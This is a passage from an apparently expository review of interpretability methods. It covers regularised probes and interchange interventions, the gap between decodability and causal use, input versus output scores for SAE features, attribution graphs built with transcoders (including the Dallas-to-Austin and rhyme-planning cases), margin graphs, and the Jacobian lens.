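Suppose a high-variance direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while a low-variance direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. If the target has a variance of 1, the first direction accounts for 25% of it and the second for 1%. Without a penalty, their weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the low-variance direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 1/4.1, or about 0.24, and 0.001/0.1001, or about 0.01. The penalty barely changes the weight on the high-variance direction but makes the weight on the low-variance one about a thousand times smaller.

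The quiet direction's covariance could even be due to chance. With 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target typically gets a weight of about 1/(0.01 × √8000), or 1.1, which is more than four times the loud direction's weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted probes for the birth year to the layer-8 activation at the end of the name. They then ran interchange interventions on pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. In each pair, they replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's.

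| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the edit | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS, trained on the effects of edits | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors in the two columns are mean squared errors on different scales. The probe without a penalty predicted the birth year most accurately, but editing the activation along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation alone. Editing along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error.

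A test on new names would have revealed the problem here. On held-out data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Their other experiment shows that such a test isn't always enough.

That experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols that depend on them. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires the probability of each hidden state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. They fitted probes for these probabilities to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. The unpenalised probe had an error of about 0.0001, compared with 0.004 for the penalised one. But edits based on the unpenalised probe had almost no effect, leaving an output error of 0.21, while edits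 based on the penalised probe reduced the output error to 0.002. When the researchers held back a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate on unseen sequences, so it had found real information, though the network didn't use it.

A penalty that is too large also does harm, because it makes w nearly proportional to the covariance alone. This favours directions with high variance even if they are barely related to the target. The highest-variance direction in the Llama activations had a variance of 25,570, a standard deviation of about 160. If that direction had a correlation of only 0.02 with a target of standard deviation 1, its covariance would be 3.2, more than three times that of the useful direction in the example. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose edits work best, instead of the one that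 reads the concept most accurately.

For a yes-or-no concept, the direction of covariance is the same as the difference in means. A regression probe therefore approaches the difference in means as its penalty grows very large. The difference in means avoids directions with little variance, which may help explain why removing differences in means worked so much better than repeated probing in BERT.

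The derivation shows why an unpenalised regression can fail, but doesn't prove that a penalised one will find the direction the model uses. It also doesn't cover classifiers, which are the more common kind of probe, and the experiments include only one large language model. Agreement with DAS is useful evidence, but DAS can find directions that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### When information moves

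A probe can also miss information that the model uses to reach its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. It divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the others and provides the answer.

In one experiment, researchers took an image with two shapes, A and B, and made a copy with only B removed. They then patched A's activation, and nothing else, from the two-shape image into the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, so A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the number of shapes poorly from such tokens at those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but patching the same tokens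 no longer changed the answer.

The CLS token showed a similar delay. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later updates can override the patched value. By the final layers, the shape tokens may hold an accurate count that no later step copies to the CLS token.

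The middle-layer tokens may also represent something cruder than the exact count. In one test, patching the shared shape's token from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the answer only to 2. A probe for "more than one shape" might have worked better than a probe for the exact number. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, with 768 coordinates per activation, which makes a weak signal hard to detect. Their low accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the information was absent or could not be read linearly.

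In small language models trained on brackets, information may matter at one step and be unnecessary at another. To complete a sequence such as "([{}])", a model must match each closing bracket with the most recent one still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) decoded how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions that encoded this depth had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about 1 point.

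Sharma and colleagues also edited the quantities that determine where the network attends, and found that information about nesting depth and distance did help with the matching. A researcher who saw only the earlier result, from removing this information at one place, could have wrongly concluded that the whole network ignores nesting depth.

### Where reading and altering agree

Reading a feature and altering it are most likely to support the same conclusion when the probe follows substantial variation in natural activations and later layers still use those activations. The label must also match what the model computes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models, one in which the two methods appear to agree and one in which they appear to disagree, though the comparison also shows how much the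 result depends on the label.

The models process both text and images, but all the test prompts were text. In one task, the models judged whether a described walk ended where it began, and in the other they evaluated logical expressions. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average representation of images from the average representation of text, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered.

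In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 reduced accuracy on the walks by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. A probe that used only this direction at layer 5 distinguished prompts about walks from prompts about logic with 100% accuracy.

BAGEL has separate paths for interpreting and generating images. In the interpretation path, the corresponding direction separated the two kinds of prompt with 73% accuracy at layer 27, but removing it across the late layers did not reliably harm spatial tasks more than the comparison tasks. Removing 16 directions instead reduced accuracy by 20 points on spatial tasks and 32 points on the comparison tasks. The information could be decoded from this path, but none of the edits to it isolated a spatial contribution. By contrast, removing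 the direction from the image-generation path harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than the comparison tasks.

In Chameleon, the probe only identified which task a prompt came from, and the two tasks use different words, so the agreement is less complete than it looks. In a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, random single directions identified the task with 82.5% accuracy on average, while the direction whose removal had a strong selective effect did so with only 54% accuracy.

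Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted another set of probes, using only prompts about walks, to determine whether the walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point. From Chameleon's whole layer-5 activation, these probes were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. But probes generally did poorly when given only the directions that mattered under ablation. In Chameleon, reading and altering activations pointed to the same layer and direction, but did not establish that the direction represented the walker's position.

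Chameleon's accuracy on the walks fell so far, from 42.0% to 14.4%, that the result also calls for caution. These questions have only two possible answers, so a model that had just lost track of the route could still get about half of them right by guessing. Many answers must have become invalid or systematically wrong, which means the edit did more than remove the model's knowledge of the route. Performance on logical expressions did not change, which rules out a general failure to answer. Still, the result would be easier to interpret if the navigation answers had been tested for validity, with a check like the one Tiwari and colleagues used.

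Reading and altering a feature give more clearly matching results in work on speech. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examined whether models that take recordings as input use prosody, the rhythm and tone of speech. Prosody could be decoded from activations at a late layer. Shifting the activation along the difference between the two classes' mean activations changed the answer in the expected direction, and so did patching in natural activations from recordings of the opposite class. But the models' ordinary answers reflected only part of the prosodic information in the activations. Measuring how much of prosody's normal effect passes through this representation would require holding the representation at its old value while changing the recording.

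*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found much weaker agreement for a speaker's emotion. Some emotional information lay outside the part of the activation that the final readout responds to. A probe could recover this information, but swapping it between matched recordings had little effect on the answer. In one model and dataset, the effect was largest in the middle layers.

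### Features that detect and features that promote

An SAE feature can detect a concept without making the model more likely to mention it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured detection and promotion separately in two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding to list the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

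A feature in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

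Few features scored highly on both measures. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. Choosing features by the text that activates them, as researchers usually do, therefore tends to select poor features for steering.

Arad and colleagues report that keeping only features with high output scores made steering two to three times better than in the AxBench comparison. Some of that improvement came from rerunning the experiment, not from selecting features. At layer 20, AxBench had reported a score of 0.19 for SAEs, while Arad and colleagues obtained 0.29 before selection and 0.55 after it. At layer 31, selection raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

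Neither score is enough to find the features that link a concept to an answer. A "spider" feature in the leg-counting prompt might activate on "webs" and promote "8" through later layers. If its list contained only words for spiders, its input score would be low because "webs" is not on the list, and its output score would be low because the feature doesn't make the model write "spider". The middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found that both scores were low, may contain many such features.

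A strong steering effect may also come partly from other features. If two feature directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 times one of them also adds 5 to the projection on the other. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested features that were more active on unsafe requests than on neutral text, and measured how far each one had to be amplified to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed less amplification. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but only about −0.2 to −0.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. If amplifying a feature slightly causes refusals, the effect may therefore come partly from neighbours that promote refusal, and the feature itself may not represent danger or refusal.

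The difference between what a feature detects and what it promotes also affects how researchers should label it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on the passages that activate a feature with labels based on the tokens it promotes. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the feature if the label was right. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones, then asked another model which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. Labels based on activating passages generally did better on the input test, labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, and combining both sources usually worked best.

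They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different parts of one meaning. One such feature activated on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

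Both studies measured open-ended text, which may be a poor guide to how a feature affects a particular decision. A feature that activates on women's CVs might make a model more likely to write "she" without affecting whether it rejects the applicant. To show that the feature affects hiring decisions, a researcher would have to edit it while the model is making one.

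## Tracing a path from prompt to answer with attribution graphs

Editing a feature can show that it affects an answer, but not the steps in between, and the researcher must already know which feature to edit. An attribution graph helps with both problems by mapping, for one prompt and one answer token, how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer's logit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that most later work uses.

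### Making the model linear on one prompt

Suppose a model has a "spider" feature in an early layer and an "eight legs" feature in a later one. It is hard to say how much the first contributes to the second, because the feed-forward blocks between them are nonlinear. The effect of one input to a block depends on all the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes a block's input x and predicts the block's output:

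z = ReLU(W x + c)

TC(x) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training makes TC(x) as close as possible to the real output while keeping most of the feature values z at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W), which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. This makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But the cross-layer version also hid a pattern, possibly present in the original model, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other.

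Transcoders are too inaccurate to stand in for the model by themselves. Ameisen and colleagues put one with 10 million features into an 18-layer research model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it left out tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence. To close the gap, researchers add an error term for every block and position. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write it as

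error(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

where MLP(x) is the block's real output. With the errors added back as constants, the output on this prompt is exactly the original model's. That is true by construction, and would be true even of a transcoder that had learned nothing, because the error terms would then make up the whole output.

The remaining nonlinear parts are the attention weights and the rescaling at each layer, and researchers freeze both at their values for this prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

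A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛᵀ J uₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's value, dₛ is its decoder direction and uₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source to the target. For a cross-layer feature, the formula sums the contributions from every layer the feature writes to before the target.

Suppose the feature "spider" has a value of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder vector of the feature "eight legs" is (0.5, 1). If both features are at the same position and nothing changes the vector on the way, the edge between them is 2 × (0.3 + 0.8) = 2.2. If an attention head instead copies the vector from "webs" to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5, the edge is 1.1. The edges into a feature come from other features, the token embeddings and the error terms, and apart from constants, they add up to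 the feature's value before the ReLU.

### Scoring and pruning the graph

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which barely matter. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If P is the matrix of these shares, then P² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, P³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

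B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Two scores measure how much of this influence the features explain. Suppose the logit of "8" gets 0.6 of its input from "spider" and 0.4 from an error term, while "spider" gets 0.75 of its input from the embedding of "webs" and 0.25 from another error term. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt, 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The completeness score, which also gives credit for influence traced only part of the way, is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the answer. The logit has a weight of 1 and "spider" a weight of 0.6, so completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6, or about 0.66.

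On a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", whose answer is "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. So even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the answer started in error terms, which nobody can interpret.

Pruning keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence, then removes weak edges in a similar way. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87.

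### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". As in the leg-counting prompt, the natural intermediate step, Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might have skipped this step by memorising a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

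Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand and found two routes through the graph. On one, the token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. On the other, the word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that promote the name of a capital city. Both routes lead to features that raise the logit of "Austin". The researchers say that the two-step process, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, exists alongside a shortcut.

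They then tested the graph in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the features that promote "Austin", but barely affected the features that promote capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals.

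For the most informative test, the researchers identified a group of California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". General disruption of the model's processing would be very unlikely to produce that particular city. If the California features had only promoted words associated with California, "Los Angeles" would have been just as reasonable an answer, so the model evidently combined the inserted state with the request for a capital.

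The swap shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much of the effect of "Dallas" normally passes through them. Measuring that would require changing the city in the prompt while holding the state features at their values from the original prompt.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A graph can also show when a model selects a word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to select a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

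The researchers suppressed these two features and strengthened one for "green", trying the edit at each token. The edit changed the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, since they promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". Suppressing them led to a different transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the inserted word 70% of the time.

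The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some planned words.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both caused the model to produce that word and led it to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. Being able to decode the future word was not enough, because a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs without needing to plan them.

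The simplest task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and its graphs contained features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". Setting these planning features to zero reduced the probability of "an" on prompts the model had answered correctly, and multiplying them by five greatly increased it on prompts the model had answered incorrectly. Multiplying random features did not help. The edits also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which usually failed the task, so those models had part of the mechanism.

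A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because its direction is similar to the one that promotes "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others, which kept the boost from acting through intermediate features. The boost then hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect had depended on them.

They found much less planning in rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, they took the second lines written with and without the replacement, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme with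 either line, so the models had carried the rhyme forward but had not chosen the earlier words to fit it.

This test is more systematic than the one on Claude, and it suggests that the "rabbit" result doesn't apply to all models. It doesn't directly contradict that result, because the models are different and the automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed some. In ordinary prose, steering on features for specific words did sometimes make the larger models write whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "in the night".

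### When the graph and the model disagree

Every edge in an attribution graph describes the transcoder version of the model, which could reach the same answer as the original model by a different process. The error terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match on the original prompt, so the match isn't evidence that they use the same process. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which agrees with the curve at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

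They measured how often the two diverge in the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the original model and recorded the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. In another test, they made the same edits in both versions and compared the changes that followed. One layer after the edit, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so long paths are less reliable than short ones.

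Some of the apparent confirmations are automatic. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer. When researchers edit A, they usually freeze attention and fix the output of the feed-forward blocks up to a chosen layer. The direct effect on B is then almost certain to appear, because it follows from the same linear arithmetic that produced the edge. Checking whether C and the answer change as predicted is a stronger test, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

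Their edits also had to be large, because setting features to zero often changed too little. The researchers pushed features to negative values, and sometimes inserted features at well above their usual strength. Ameisen and colleagues think such large edits were needed because the selected features make up only part of the mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so their results are weaker evidence of an effect's size than of its direction.

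It also matters which model a researcher edits. Yang and colleagues traced graphs in Gemma 3 4B, which processes both images and text, and found that changing the features in a graph changed the output. But they made all of these edits in a version of the model with transcoders in place of the feed-forward blocks. Their results confirm that the graphs describe this replacement model, but don't show whether the original Gemma works the same way.

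### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many of the failures have known causes.

Error terms sometimes dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. This is a serious problem for safety research, where the most interesting prompts are often unusual.

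Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one place to another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention found it by matching the word "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains attention weights by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

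The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter to the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "unable to answer" features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing matched prompts about Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin".

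The simplified diagrams rely on human judgement. Transcoders split concepts just as SAEs do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They therefore group similar features, and they do this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough. One feature in their Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Grouping by hand would let researchers choose groups that give the result they want, but Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their groups and labels before running the edits. Labels can still be wrong. Researchers first thought that a feature that detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5, and they corrected the mistake only because they could test every two-digit sum.

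Each attribution graph covers one prompt, so a single graph can give an incomplete picture of what related prompts have in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

### Features that cross the cutoff

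An attribution graph can also mislead about the features it does include. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs between SAEs at neighbouring layers that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A small edit in one layer can change which features the next layer's SAE keeps, but the graph is calculated as if the same features stayed active.

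Suppose the SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An edit lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The third feature then replaces the second, so the second feature's value falls from 3.0 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 3.0. The graph predicts only that the second feature will fall by 0.1, so it misses nearly all of the change. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move to change whether the SAE keeps it.

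In five pairs of public SAEs trained on small Pythia models, ablating one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed the set 19% to 25% of the time.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives but applies them to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and then picks the highest scores again. Its predictions are exact if the layers between the two SAEs respond linearly to the edit. The following results are for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M.

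| What the graph predicts | Standard graph's error | Margin graph's error | Error if it predicts no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer's features after ablating one feature | 0.739 | 0.121 | 1 |
| After halving one feature | 0.702 | 0.042 | 1 |
| After reducing one feature by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1 |
| After ablating all 16 active features | 0.631 | 0.670 | 1 |
| Model's preference for the correct verb form | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.237 |

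The first four rows give the error as a share of the real change, and the last gives it in logits. Most of the improvement came from picking the features again. A version that used every score but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516 across the three single-feature edits combined, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. The margin graph's advantage disappeared when Li ablated all 16 features, because the model's response to such a large edit is far from linear.

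For the last row, Li put each graph's predicted features back into the model and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Surprisingly, although the margin graph had predicted the features much better, it predicted this preference less accurately than guessing that it would not change.

The small example shows how this can happen. If the second and third features have perpendicular directions, replacing one with the other changes the SAE's reconstruction by a vector of length 4.2, even though no score changed by more than 0.1. If the model's real activation hardly changed, the SAE's error term must change by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the error term at its old value, so it couldn't cancel the change in the reconstruction. Across the five pairs, the entering and leaving features typically produced a change 1.25 to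 1.72 times as long as the real change in the activation.

Many of the features that switch on or off after an edit therefore reflect how the SAE divides up the activation, rather than a large change in what the model computes. This also affects paths with several steps. When Li predicted features two layers ahead through the SAE in the middle, the error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. A derivative through both layers that skipped the middle SAE had an error of 0.053. The predictions through the middle SAE left out the change in its error term, and ordinary attribution graphs also treat error terms as constants.

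The cutoff partly explains why SAEs trained with different random seeds give different graphs. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of a second SAE's features. The second SAE's graph could then reproduce 85% of the squared strength of the first SAE's graph when it included all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when it included just the active ones. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Two graphs may therefore differ more than the computations they describe.

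Li's study covers small models, and its output test covers one grammar task. It used SAEs, whereas Anthropic's graphs use transcoders that give each feature its own threshold. Those features also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not measure how often. The problem seems more likely to affect Yang and colleagues' graphs, because their transcoders keep only the 48 highest values. With ordinary ReLU features, which rise gradually from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. For a single edit, a researcher can avoid the problem by running the model again. Li found that rerunning the relevant layer for 48 edits took 2.9 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

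### Tracing through neurons

If the model's own neurons are a reasonable unit, a researcher can trace a path without training a transcoder, and the graph needs no error terms for the feed-forward blocks. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". They chose a set of neurons, the circuit, and measured how much of this preference it could produce. Let m be the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Then

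faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

where neurons that are not intact are set to their average values. Their completeness measure has the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good here, unlike in Anthropic's graphs.

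About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues kept the circuits this small partly by using the neurons' individual values instead of the block's combined output, which earlier work had used. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also ranked neurons with RelP, a gradient method that holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed and needs only one backward pass. But a circuit described by its connections needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

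They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these that had especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", a group that promotes capitals in general, and one that promotes Austin in particular. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made it name capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron in layer 23 could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state.

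Finding the same steps in a different model with different units is good evidence that the Dallas result isn't an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder. However, the researchers knew which six groups to look for when they picked the 23 neurons, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

Researchers disagree about whether transcoders or neurons give better graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better on their measures, but Arora and colleagues object that the comparison used only neurons above a certain activation. Neuron graphs also freeze attention, so they have the same limitation on questions like the one about 1945. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

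### Software for checking a graph

Readers can check some of these claims with the open library *circuit-tracer*. It computes a graph for any prompt on a model with trained transcoders, displays it in a browser, and lets the user set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. Hanna and Ameisen used it for their Qwen-3 experiments. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library's release and a version on Neuronpedia, where users can explore graphs without installing anything. Neuronpedia also hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

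With these tools, a reader can check a feature's label against the passages that activate it, see how much of the answer depends on error terms, and repeat an edit on new prompts. But the tools work only on models whose weights are public, so outsiders can inspect Anthropic's published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku without being able to repeat the swap that produced "Sacramento". If a model has no transcoders, someone must also train them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

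## Reading activations as words and editing them

Researchers have to name a transcoder feature or a neuron by working out what it responds to, and they can get the name wrong. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two tools that turn an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs. Researchers can also change the words and put the change back into the model to test whether the model uses a concept they have found.

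### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens, an older tool, multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding, as if no layers remained. It works fairly well near the end of a network but poorly in earlier layers, which may represent a concept along a different direction than the last layer does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference.

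To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculated how a very small change to that layer's activation h at position t would change the last layer's activation at the same position and at each later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They averaged the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

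The averaged matrix then stands in for all the remaining layers:

scores = softmax(U norm(J h))

Here U is the unembedding and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Sorting the scores ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Suppose the last layer represents "spider" along (1, 0), an earlier layer represents it along (0.6, 0.8), and J turns the earlier direction into the later one. Ignoring the rescaling, the Jacobian lens gives the activation (3, 1) a "spider" score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is the projection from the first example. The activation (0.8, −0.6) has no component along (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0. The logit lens, which uses (1, 0) at every layer, would give it a score of 0.8. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is the lens vector for "spider" at the earlier layer, and every token in the vocabulary has a lens vector at each layer.

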